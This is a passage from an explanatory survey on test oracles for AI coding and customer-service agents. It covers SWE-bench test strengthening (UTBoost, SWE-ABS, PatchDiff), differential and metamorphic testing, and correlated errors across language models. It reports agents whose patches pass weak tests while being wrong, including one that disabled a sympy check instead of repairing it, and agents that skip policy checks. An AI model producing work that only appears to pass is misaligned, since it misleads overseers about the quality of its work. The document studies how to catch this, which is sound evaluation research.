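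If the tester changes the input to 3, 1, 2, the mutant that drops repeated numbers correctly returns 1, 2, 3, so it survives even a perfect check of the output. A low mutation score can therefore come from weak checks or from badly chosen inputs. For this reason, Staats and colleagues treat mutation testing as a measure of the tests and the oracle together.

The mutation score has two weaknesses. First, some planted changes don't affect a program's output, such as one that makes a sorting program swap two equal numbers. No test should reject these equivalent mutants, so someone has to recognise them and leave them out of the count. Second, the score covers only the kinds of fault the tester planted, so a high score means little if real mistakes look different.

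### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a natural place to try these ideas because it grades each solution with tests that developers wrote for one particular fix. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, but it is hard to tell whether tests are complete by reading them.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on both the gold patch and agent patches that had passed. Two of the researchers reviewed each case where the gold patch and an agent's patch behaved differently. They found insufficient tests in 26 of 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. Another tool, PatchDiff, also relies on comparing the behavior of gold and agent patches.

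One task concerns seaborn, a charting library. Its curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in either of two columns, x and y, but the original test removed values from both columns in the same rows. An agent's patch cleaned each column separately and raised an error if they ended up with different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had missing values.

Yu and colleagues also found bugs in the code that extracts test results from the log. It sometimes parsed a comment as a test name, and fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the new tests and the repaired code changed 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified from pass to fail. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the runner-up.

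After UTBoost, its first author, Boxi Yu, led a second project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It used a more aggressive method, which strengthened the tests in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests never run. GPT-5 receives the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then reviews the new tests and loosens any requirements that only the gold patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, an analysis tool identifies the lines the gold patch changed and nearby lines that affect or depend on them. If the tests don't run all of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to cover the rest.

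Looking for lines that the tests don't execute isn't enough to catch a weak test, as an example from Django, a framework for building websites, shows. The issue asked developers to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method uses an environment variable, which can hold only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 patches from agents didn't. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so the 25 patches passed even though the test executed the important line.

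The second stage uses mutation testing to check the tests. GPT-5 alters the gold patch to produce a wrong patch that still passes the original tests. In the Django task, deleting the conversion would produce such a patch. Three language models then vote on whether the mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch. If a wrong mutant also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a new test to reject it. For Django, this test could use the number 123456 as the password. If an equivalent mutant fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

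Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They count a task as strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass now fails.

| | UTBoost tests | SWE-ABS tests | SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 doubtful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks strengthened, out of 500 | 10 (2%) | 251 (50.2%) | 206 |
| Patches rejected, out of 11,041 | 105 | 2,184 (19.78%) | 1,683 |
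| Average fall in an agent's score | 0.70 points | 14.56 points | 11.22 points |

The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. Harder tasks did not have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had solved only 45.89%, SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97.

The comparison with UTBoost is less one-sided than it looks, partly because UTBoost's own count of 26 tasks was based on patches from 2024, and newer agents may no longer make some of the mistakes that its tests catch. The two projects also used different models. In SWE-ABS, the initial tests written by GPT-5 strengthened 190 tasks on their own. Covering unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Much of the advantage over UTBoost may therefore come from a better model and better instructions.

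### Do the new tests reject correct patches?

Every patch that fails a new test lowers an agent's score, whether the patch or the test is at fault. Yu and colleagues therefore inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand. They found that 53 tasks (10.6%) had tests that required some peculiarity of the gold patch. In one of these tasks, pytest, a testing tool, crashed when it tried to print certain values. The gold patch fixed the crash and happened to shorten the printed text to 42 characters. The issue specified no length, but a new test rejected anything longer. Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating the main results. The last column of the table excludes the 53 tasks, and 15% of the patches still fail.

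This check is useful, but it doesn't establish that the rejected patches are wrong. The researchers looked for unfair tests in their own work, and someone who reads a test next to the gold patch can easily overlook a valid solution that the test doesn't allow for and the gold patch doesn't use. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. But these categories describe what was wrong with a patch, and the researchers report no separate count of patches that were correct. Their language models agreed with human judgements on 98 of 100 mutants, which is reassuring about the mutants but doesn't test the agents' patches.

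Some rejections are easy to defend. Django's administration pages should show a "Save as new" button to anyone with permission to add records, but one agent's patch showed it only to people who could also change records. The password example is more debatable. As SWE-ABS summarises it, the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably accept a patch that handles only text.

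A better check would give independent programmers a random sample of rejected patches, along with the issue but without the gold patch, and ask whether each patch solves the problem. Until somebody does this, the 19.78% is best read as a rough estimate. The original scores were almost certainly too high, because it would take a very large number of unfair tests to explain the whole effect. The exact size of the correction and the new ranking of the agents are less certain.

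### Faults that leave the end state intact

Even if all these gaps were closed, so that a grader accepted every correct end state and rejected every wrong one, it could still miss faults in the run itself. For instance, a tester could take a good τ-bench run and remove only the request for confirmation and the customer's answer. A grader that inspects only the end state must give the original and altered runs the same verdict, so it either accepts a run that broke the policy or rejects a good one.

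## Differential testing against a second solution

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can compare a program's output with that of a second program. An airline testing a program that calculates refunds could ask another team to write a second one from the same fare rules, give both the same 10,000 bookings and check by hand only the bookings on which they differ. Davis and Weyuker described this method in 1981 and called the second program a pseudo-oracle. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) lists several ways to reduce the work. The second program can be slow, since it is only used for testing, and sometimes an older version or another existing system can take its place.

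*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) applied the idea to C compilers, which suit it because several companies had already written one. In this method, called differential testing, McKeeman's team at the computer maker DIGITAL generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared what the compiled programs printed.

Most of the work went into generating the random programs. A string of random characters rarely gets past a compiler's first stage, so the team moved in seven steps from random characters to programs that compile, run and print their variables. Bugs turned up early. One compiler failed on 0x000001 if it had too many leading zeros, and another crashed on 1E1000. Computers could run millions of tests, and people had to check only the few in which the results differed or a compiler crashed or hung. Csmith, a later generator of random C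 programs, has found a few hundred bugs in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

Differential testing gives two systems, A and B, the same input *x*. If *x* has only one correct output and A(*x*) ≠ B(*x*), at least one system is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If A(*x*) = B(*x*), either both systems are right or both have made the same mistake, and a tester can't tell which from the outputs alone. If *x* has several correct outputs, A and B can differ and both be right.

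Two C compilers can give different results without either being faulty, for instance when a program shifts a number by more bits than the number has. McKeeman's team therefore reran each suspicious program with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded the program if it broke the language standard. Csmith avoids the problem by generating only programs with a single interpretation. Compiler testing works well partly because testers can use a written standard to decide which differences to ignore.

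With three or more systems, testers can suspect whichever is in the minority, but Patel and Hierons point out that the majority can be wrong. They also note that comparing outputs can't reveal coincidental correctness. One proposal they discuss would compare records of how an old and a new version of a program executed. This might expose a fault that doesn't change the output, but they see little evidence that it works beyond comparing versions of one program.

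### Do separately written programs fail independently?

If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Agreement would then be strong evidence that both are right. Engineers relied on this reasoning in N-version programming, where several separately written programs run on the same input and a vote decides the output. Some also argued that two versions could be tested against each other on huge numbers of inputs without anyone checking the outputs that matched.

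In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project.

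Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, only about 126 inputs would have made two or more versions fail.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and a preliminary analysis found that every shared fault affected versions from both universities. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. This made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of them among the 231. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people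 make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment used one fairly small program, and the researchers did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. They also counted every input on which two or more versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. A differential test would catch those differences, so failing versions may have agreed on fewer than 1,255 inputs. Still, the experiment undermines any argument that treats agreement between separate programs as proof that they are correct.

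### How PatchDiff compares two patches

SWE-bench has a second solution for every task, the gold patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) used it to examine 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the coding agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. As a simpler first check, Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, leaving out tests of coding style and tests with unstable results. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. This alone lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

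To find mistakes that the developers' tests don't cover, they built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that distinguish an agent's patch from the gold patch. PatchDiff works as follows:

1. It skips any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch applied, and traces which functions lead to code that either patch changed. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code.
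3. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. The model writes ten test files and gets up to two rounds to repair tests that fail under both patches.
4. It discards tests that also exercise other functions directly. It runs the rest 20 times under each patch, and keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

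The researchers then inspected a sample of the differences by hand. This was necessary partly because the last filter is fairly lenient. A test that randomly fails 5% of the time, regardless of the patch, would get through it nearly half the time.

Wang and colleagues give an example from sympy, a Python library for algebra. Users can turn off sympy's automatic evaluation of expressions. When one user did this and created a point with the coordinates 1 and 2, sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The fault lay in how the code used `im`, a function for finding a number's imaginary part. With evaluation off, the result of `im` counted as true for every number, including ordinary ones. The two patches changed the same check. In simplified form, for each coordinate `c`:

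```
Original:           if im(c) counts as true, raise the error
Gold patch:         if im(c) is known not to be zero, raise the error
CodeStory's patch:  if evaluation is on and im(c) counts as true, raise the error
```

Both patches remove the unwanted error and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test turns evaluation off and tries to create a `Point2D` with a coordinate that really is imaginary. Sympy correctly raises the error with the gold patch but accepts the invalid point with CodeStory's patch, because the agent disabled the check instead of repairing it.

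### A difference is not yet a fault

PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the gold patch. If all of these were wrong, the agents' scores would fall by 17.3 points on average, and LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands would shrink from 7.2 points to 2.2. But when Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260, they were certain the patch was wrong in only 22 cases (28.6%). In 4 cases the patch was certainly right. Two of these differed from the gold patch only because the gold patch included a change unrelated to the issue, and in the other two the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

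They couldn't decide about the remaining 51. One concerns matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users tried to save certain figures for later. The agent's patch stops the crash, but a reloaded figure loses its link to the canvas it was drawn on. The gold patch keeps the canvas accessible. The user who filed the issue asked for the crash to be fixed and didn't mention the canvas, so both behaviours may be acceptable.

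Wang and colleagues estimated how many of all the passing patches are wrong by assuming that their sample was typical. At the sample's rate of 28.6%, about 74 of the 260 divergent patches are wrong. They added 23 patches that had failed the full set of developer tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged, for a total of about 97 out of 877, which the paper reports as 11.0%. Its introduction gives the resulting inflation in the agents' scores as 6.4 points, while its abstract gives 6.2. The introduction's figure is closer to what these numbers imply, since 97 wrong patches in 1,500 attempts (500 tasks for each of three agents) come to about 6.5 points.

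The 11% counts every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the figure would be about 31%. A better test generator wouldn't narrow this range, because the missing information is about what the users wanted. A GitHub issue specifies behaviour much less completely than the C standard does. SWE-ABS, which also uses the gold patch as its reference, has the same problem whenever it rejects a patch for behaviour that the issue leaves open.

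Agreement with the gold patch doesn't prove that an agent worked the problem out. In a side experiment on 133 of the patches, 15 were identical to the gold patch. Some fixes are so small that most programmers would write them the same way, but an agent could also have remembered the patch. PatchDiff compares only finished code, so it can't distinguish a remembered patch from one the agent worked out.

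### Delta: comparing rewards instead of actions

A patch is a program, so a tester can run it on new inputs and observe its behavior. It is less clear what to compare between agent runs, because the end state may not show that an agent broke a rule, and two good runs rarely follow the same trajectory. A useful score would reflect the quality of the whole run without requiring the agents to act alike.

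Such scores exist in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, a tool for testing reinforcement learning agents that control simulated machines. In one environment, an agent earns reward by making a two-legged robot walk forward without falling. The robot may stay upright but walk inefficiently, and nobody knows the highest reward the agent could have earned from a given starting position.

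Delta therefore needs a second agent for comparison, and training one from scratch is expensive. It makes use of tests that developers would run anyway. For two hours, another tool looks for starting positions that cause the agent to fail, and Delta records every run. It then trains a "challenger" on these records, without any further practice in the simulator. Finally, it places both agents in the same starting positions and reports a problem whenever

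*R*(challenger) > *R*(agent) + *δ*,

where *R* is the total reward for the run and *δ* is a margin, which He and colleagues set to zero. To choose new starting positions, Delta makes small changes to earlier ones. It favours those that led to unfamiliar situations, those where the challenger did better and those where the two agents behaved differently.

With an ordinary pseudo-oracle, a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. Here, if the challenger earns more reward, the tested agent had room for improvement. In a simulator without randomness, one such result proves that a better run was possible, at least as measured by the reward.

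Across five environments, Delta found an average of 2,518 starting positions per environment from which the challenger won. The number of positions can exceed the number of separate faults. In MountainCar, where an agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, He and colleagues found an average of 3,752 such positions, but the agent's runs from them fell into only three or four patterns of behaviour. The challenger also didn't have to be better overall. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum, its average reward was slightly below the tested agent's, yet it won from 5,450 positions. When the researchers trained the original agents further on the challengers' winning runs, average reward rose in all five environments.

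He and colleagues also argue that if the challenger fails to win, this confirms that the tested agent is close to the best possible. That conclusion seems too strong, because the challenger learned only from the tested agent's runs and may also miss a strategy the agent never tried. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the challenger may be poorly trained in situations that the safety tests rarely reached, and they describe Delta's counts as a lower bound.

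In a random environment, the challenger might win by chance, so Delta runs each agent five times from the same starting position. It then applies a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the challenger's rewards tend to rank higher, and reports a problem if the *p*-value is below 0.05. If there are no ties, the challenger has to win at least 21 of the 25 possible pairings between its runs and the agent's. When He and colleagues tried this on a one-legged hopping robot in random gusts of wind, Delta reported problems at about 88 starting positions, compared with 1,739 for the same robot without wind.

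Some of the 88 could be flukes. Delta applies the 5% threshold to each starting position separately, so if it tried 1,000 positions from which the two agents were equally good, it would still report nearly 50 of them. Developers could remove most of these by running the reported positions again.

Delta is hard to transfer to language-model agents because their benchmarks seldom have a suitable score. τ-bench's reward is 0 or 1, so two agents that both pass get the same score, however badly one treated the customer. He and colleagues suggest that developers add further concerns to the reward. An airline could subtract points when an agent changes a booking without asking for confirmation. But a developer who has written such a rule can check it directly, so the challenger adds little.

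### Comparing two language-model agents

A tester could also give the same task to agents built on two different language models. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people have begun to experiment with making many versions of a program from one specification. But two models may have learned from much of the same text, so they are probably less independent than two programmers.

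Models often make the same errors when they answer questions. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Choosing models from different companies, or more accurate ones, may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

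Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Forecasters' errors are always somewhat correlated because every forecast is compared with the same outcome, but this applies to people too.

These studies did not test agents, and an agent can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers. Two agents that book the wrong flight may well book different ones. Agents are more likely to make the same mistake when a task has an obvious shortcut, such as cancelling a ticket without checking whether it qualifies.

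Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20% of tasks. Suppose also that each task has one correct end state, and that whenever both agents are wrong, they leave the same wrong one. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of tasks and both wrong on 4%, so about 6% of their agreements will be wrong. If their errors overlap more and both are wrong on 15% of tasks, both will be right on 75%, and about 17% of their agreements will be wrong. In that case, agreement is hardly more reliable than a single agent. The disagreements are still worth checking because one agent is wrong in each, but checking them would reveal only a quarter of each agent's errors.

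A lucky success is harder to find this way because its end state is correct, so the tester would have to compare particular steps. If one agent looked up the booking date before cancelling a ticket and the other didn't, a reviewer could examine the second run more closely, though the difference alone wouldn't prove that the run was lucky. If both agents skipped the check, the comparison would miss it. References built from several passing runs have the same problem.

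Patel and Hierons recommend using separate teams, algorithms and programming languages to reduce shared faults. For an airline agent, this suggests using an ordinary program as the second solution wherever the rules are fixed. A few lines of code can check a booking record to see whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation. The code won't share a language model's tendency to skip the check, but its programmer may misread an ambiguous policy in the same way as the agent.

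## Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing needs only one program, whereas differential testing needs a second solution. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs. The tester may not know the right result for any of them, but may still know how the results should relate to each other.

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates metamorphic relations with a program that calculates the sine of an angle. Given 12, the program returns −0.5366, and few people could tell whether that is right. But sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) for every *x*, so the tester can subtract 12 from π, which gives about −8.8584, and run the program on that. If it returns −0.5366 again, it passes. If the two results differ by more than a tiny rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

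Testers usually set passing tests aside because they reveal no fault. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* to get more out of these tests. They assumed the program was still faulty despite its correct output, and used each passing test to design new ones that might expose the fault.

One example is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list. It checks the middle number, then continues in the left or right half. A faulty version skips one number whenever it moves right. Suppose the list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the program has to find 25. After checking 15, it should continue with 18, 25 and 40, but it skips 18. It still checks 25 next, because it rounds down when it calculates the middle, so it correctly returns position 6, which is a case of strong coincidental correctness. The new tests search for the neighbours of 25, which are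 18 and 40. The program should return positions 5 and 7, but it finds neither number.

### Source cases, follow-up cases and relations

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a survey that shares its main title with the 1998 report, give formal definitions. Let *f* be the function that a program is supposed to compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of *f* that links two or more inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, and their outputs, *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) to *f*(*x*<sub>n</sub>). Many relations have the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the outputs must be related in that way". For the sine function:

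*x*<sub>2</sub> = π − *x*<sub>1</sub>  ⇒  *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)

The source case is the input the tester starts with, here 12, and the follow-up case is the input derived from it, here −8.8584. A follow-up case can also depend on the source case's output. In the list search, for example, the position the program returns determines which neighbours the tester looks for. To test a program *P*, the tester replaces *f* with *P* in the relation, runs all the cases and checks whether the relation holds.

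A property of a single input, such as the rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1, is an ordinary assertion, not a metamorphic relation.

Metamorphic relations place different requirements on the second result. Two of the examples below use the equations *x* + 2*y* = 5 and 3*x* + *y* = 5, whose solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 2.

| What the relation demands | Change to the input | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
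| The same result | Write the two equations in the opposite order | The solution is still *x* = 1, *y* = 2 |
| A change in a known direction | Add a word to a web search | The search engine reports no more results than before |
| A specific new result | Swap the numbers in front of *x* and *y* in both equations | The solution becomes *x* = 2, *y* = 1 |

Segura and colleagues tested the web search relation on Google. It held, with about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". The relation is loose, because a search engine could miss half the pages that match the longer query and still satisfy it. The two relations about equations are much harder to satisfy by chance.

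### What a violation proves

If every correct program must satisfy a relation, a violation proves that the tested program is faulty, but it doesn't show which run went wrong. If the relation isn't necessary for correctness, a violation proves nothing, and it is easy to mistake an unnecessary relation for a necessary one. Segura and colleagues give sin(*x*) ≠ sin(π − *x*/2) as an example of a relation that is easy to satisfy by chance, but a correct program violates it when *x* is 0, because both sides are then 0.

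Sometimes a relation describes what users want rather than what the program should do. The 2018 survey by Chen and colleagues mentions a classification method whose users expected the order of the category labels to make no difference. The order does make a difference in this method, so a correct implementation still violated the relation. Such a violation can be useful to know about, but it is not a programming error.

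Satisfying a relation doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a set of metamorphic relations is only a partial oracle. The table shows three faulty sine programs and three true relations.

| Faulty program | sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) | sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) | sin²(*x*) + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the minus sign of negative results | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Returns twice the right result | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
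| Always returns 0 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

The first program returns the same wrong result, 0.5366, for 12 and π − 12. The second relation reveals the error because the program also returns 0.5366 for −12, when it should return the negative of its result for 12.

Adding the relation sin(*x* + 2π) = sin(*x*) to the table would not help much. It follows from the first two relations, so any program that satisfies those for every number must also satisfy this one. The third relation catches two programs that the others miss because it depends on the size of the results, whereas the others would still hold if every result were doubled.

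### Finding relations and choosing among them

Testers mostly find relations by thinking about what the program should do, without a fixed procedure. How easy this is can depend on the form of the specification. According to the 2018 survey, the usual infinite sum for the sine makes it easy to see that sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*). The relation sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) is much harder to get from the sum but follows directly from the geometric definition.

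METRIC is a method for finding metamorphic relations more systematically. The tester lists the inputs that affect the program, divides each into ranges, and considers how the results for different combinations should be related. For a program that calculates parking fees, the inputs might be the type of vehicle, the day and the number of hours. If two cases differ only in the hours, the longer stay should presumably not cost less.

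Other tools look for relations automatically. Segura and colleagues describe one that runs a program many times and searches for equations that fit the program's inputs and outputs. It generated hundreds of candidate relations for 189 mathematical functions. But if the program is faulty, an equation that fits its outputs may describe the fault, so an expert has to confirm each relation.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, tested how many relations a tester needs. They gave students three hours of training and up to ninety minutes to find relations for each program. For five programs of 153 to 929 lines, the students proposed 99 valid relations and 11 invalid ones. The valid relations exposed three real faults that nobody had planted, in two of the programs. After repairing these, the researchers made 4,733 mutants and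 measured how close the relations came to a full oracle:

share of the gap closed = (*n*<sub>relations</sub> − *n*<sub>crash</sub>) / (*n*<sub>oracle</sub> − *n*<sub>crash</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>relations</sub> is the number of mutants that the relations detected, *n*<sub>crash</sub> is the number that a tester would detect by watching only for crashes, and *n*<sub>oracle</sub> is the number that a full oracle detected. Of the 99 relations, 19 each closed at least 90% of the gap when used alone, but 14 closed less than 10%. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough to close 90%, depending on the program.

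Liu and colleagues noticed that the weakest sets contained relations that resembled each other. They asked four people to sort each program's relations into groups of similar ones, and then built sets with at most one relation from each group. In 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program, these mixed sets detected significantly more faults than random sets of the same size, and their results varied less. This is decent evidence for choosing different kinds of relation, although the programs were small. It gives a tester little guidance on how to choose them, because the number of groups people made from one program's 16 relations ranged from 4 to 10, and the 2018 survey notes that nobody has formally defined diversity.

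Experience with compilers suggests that one good relation can find more faults than many poor ones. If a program never executes certain lines on a given input, deleting them should not change its output on that input. Researchers used this relation to find over 100 faults in the C compilers GCC and LLVM. An earlier team, also using metamorphic testing, found one fault in each of two compilers.

In several experiments covered by Segura and colleagues, relations worked better when the source and follow-up cases made a program execute differently. This makes sense because if the program does almost the same thing in both runs, a fault will probably affect both results in the same way.

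### Half a million tests of language models

Researchers can test a language model's answers in the same way. Paraphrasing a question, for example, should not change the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The models had to answer questions about a text, decide whether one statement follows from another, rate how positive a text is, and name the relation between two people or things in a text.

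In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a description of a man playing music implied that he was performing. It correctly answered "neutral", since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that the description did imply he was performing. A tester can see that these two answers violate the relation even without knowing which one is right.

Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 test groups, each with a source case and its follow-up. On average, the models' outputs violated the relations in 18% of groups. The source cases came from datasets with known answers, so the researchers could also check whether each source answer was right. The percentages below are approximate and add up to slightly more than 100.

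| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation satisfied** | 53% | 27% |
| **Relation violated** | 11% | 10% |

In the 11%, the source answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the follow-up wrong. A test that checked only the source answer would have missed these errors. In the 27%, the source answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made a similar mistake both times. About 37% of the source answers were wrong, so the relations missed nearly three quarters of them.

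Some of these "wrong" answers may have been acceptable. In the relation-naming task, the dataset allows only one answer where several may be right, and 87% of the source answers were marked wrong. Without this task, the 27% falls to about 21%, but the metamorphic relations miss an even larger share of the wrong answers, roughly four in five.

On average, satisfying a relation showed that a model was consistent but gave almost no indication of whether its source answer was correct. Overall, about 63% of source answers were right, compared with 66% of those that satisfied the relation. This difference comes mostly from combining easy and hard tasks. Within each of the four tasks, the two percentages differ by about one point or less. These are averages over many relations, and some individual relations may be more informative.

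Most of the 191 relations require the result to stay the same when the input changes, and a model can satisfy these by ignoring the change. Relations that require a different result should catch this, but they can be unreliable too. When Cho and colleagues removed keywords from a text and required the answer to change, the models violated the relation in about 51% of cases where the answer to the original text was right and 55% where it was wrong.

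### False alarms

The researchers inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the way they had changed or compared the texts:

- The most common cause was a change that altered the meaning too much or too little. A program that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model can hardly be blamed for misunderstanding.
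- A second program, which measured how similar two answers were, sometimes failed to recognise equivalent ones. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because it didn't match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing.
- Some questions had several right answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model could give a different answer each time and be right both times. This caused 24% of the false alarms in the task of naming relations.

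Only one of the 967 violations came from a relation that made no sense for the input. A tester checking a sine function can calculate the follow-up case exactly and compare two numbers, but language tests need software to rewrite the input and judge whether the answers match. Errors can occur at both steps. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score in effect becomes part of the oracle.

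Violations can also occur by chance. Cho and colleagues reran the test groups that had failed, for a total of ten runs each. Of these groups, 62% failed in more than half of the runs and 28% in all ten, and the researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern. That seems too optimistic, since the other 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. One of the 36 relations repeated the input unchanged and required the same answer, and the models violated it in 10% of cases. This relation covered a somewhat different mix of tasks from the others, but the result suggests that a large part of the 18% average violation rate is unrelated to changes in the input. A tester should therefore run the source and follow-up cases several times each and compare how often each answer appears.

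### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions, but still make some when the question changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family has an original question and three variants with different names, wording or layout. The variants need the same kind of reasoning but may have different answers. Every question has a known answer, so the researchers didn't need metamorphic relations to grade responses. They used the families to measure how reliable the models are.

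Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score, "family pass^4", estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right if it tries each of a family's four questions four times. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3, because the question with the mistake has a pass^4 of 5/15.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. Much of this drop comes from requiring every try to succeed, as with pass^8 on τ-bench. If sixteen tries were independent and each had a 97% chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 61% of the time. The family scores were higher than that because the models' mistakes clustered in certain questions.

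The variants were not harder than the originals either. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failure on the others. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. A tester who had tried only one of those three would have concluded that nearly all the models could do the task.

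These results are more encouraging for metamorphic testing than those of Cho and colleagues. If a model fails on one variant and succeeds on the others, a relation between them can expose the failure even when the tester doesn't know the answers. But the tester has to pick the right variant, and some mistakes appear only when the variant changes the right answer. For example, a model that has memorised a puzzle's answer would pass any number of paraphrases. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a detail that Kelly and colleagues had altered.

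The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed on it, so the percentages don't represent performance on everyday questions. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody measured how they would do on all 16.

These are also single questions that models answer without tools, not agent tasks. With an agent, a tester must also decide which actions should stay the same and which should change. Terragni lists relations for agents as an open problem.

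## Metamorphic tests for agents

If an agent succeeded only because of an accidental feature of the task, a tester should be able to make it fail by changing that feature and keeping the requirement the same. Metamorphic relations offer a systematic way to do this, and they turn the counterfactual definition of a lucky success into a runnable test.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book the cheapest of three flights, which cost $310, $340 and $395. All three are student fares, so the agent must also check the customer's profile for student status. The search tool happens to list the $310 flight first. The agent books it, the customer is a student, and the grader marks the run as a pass.

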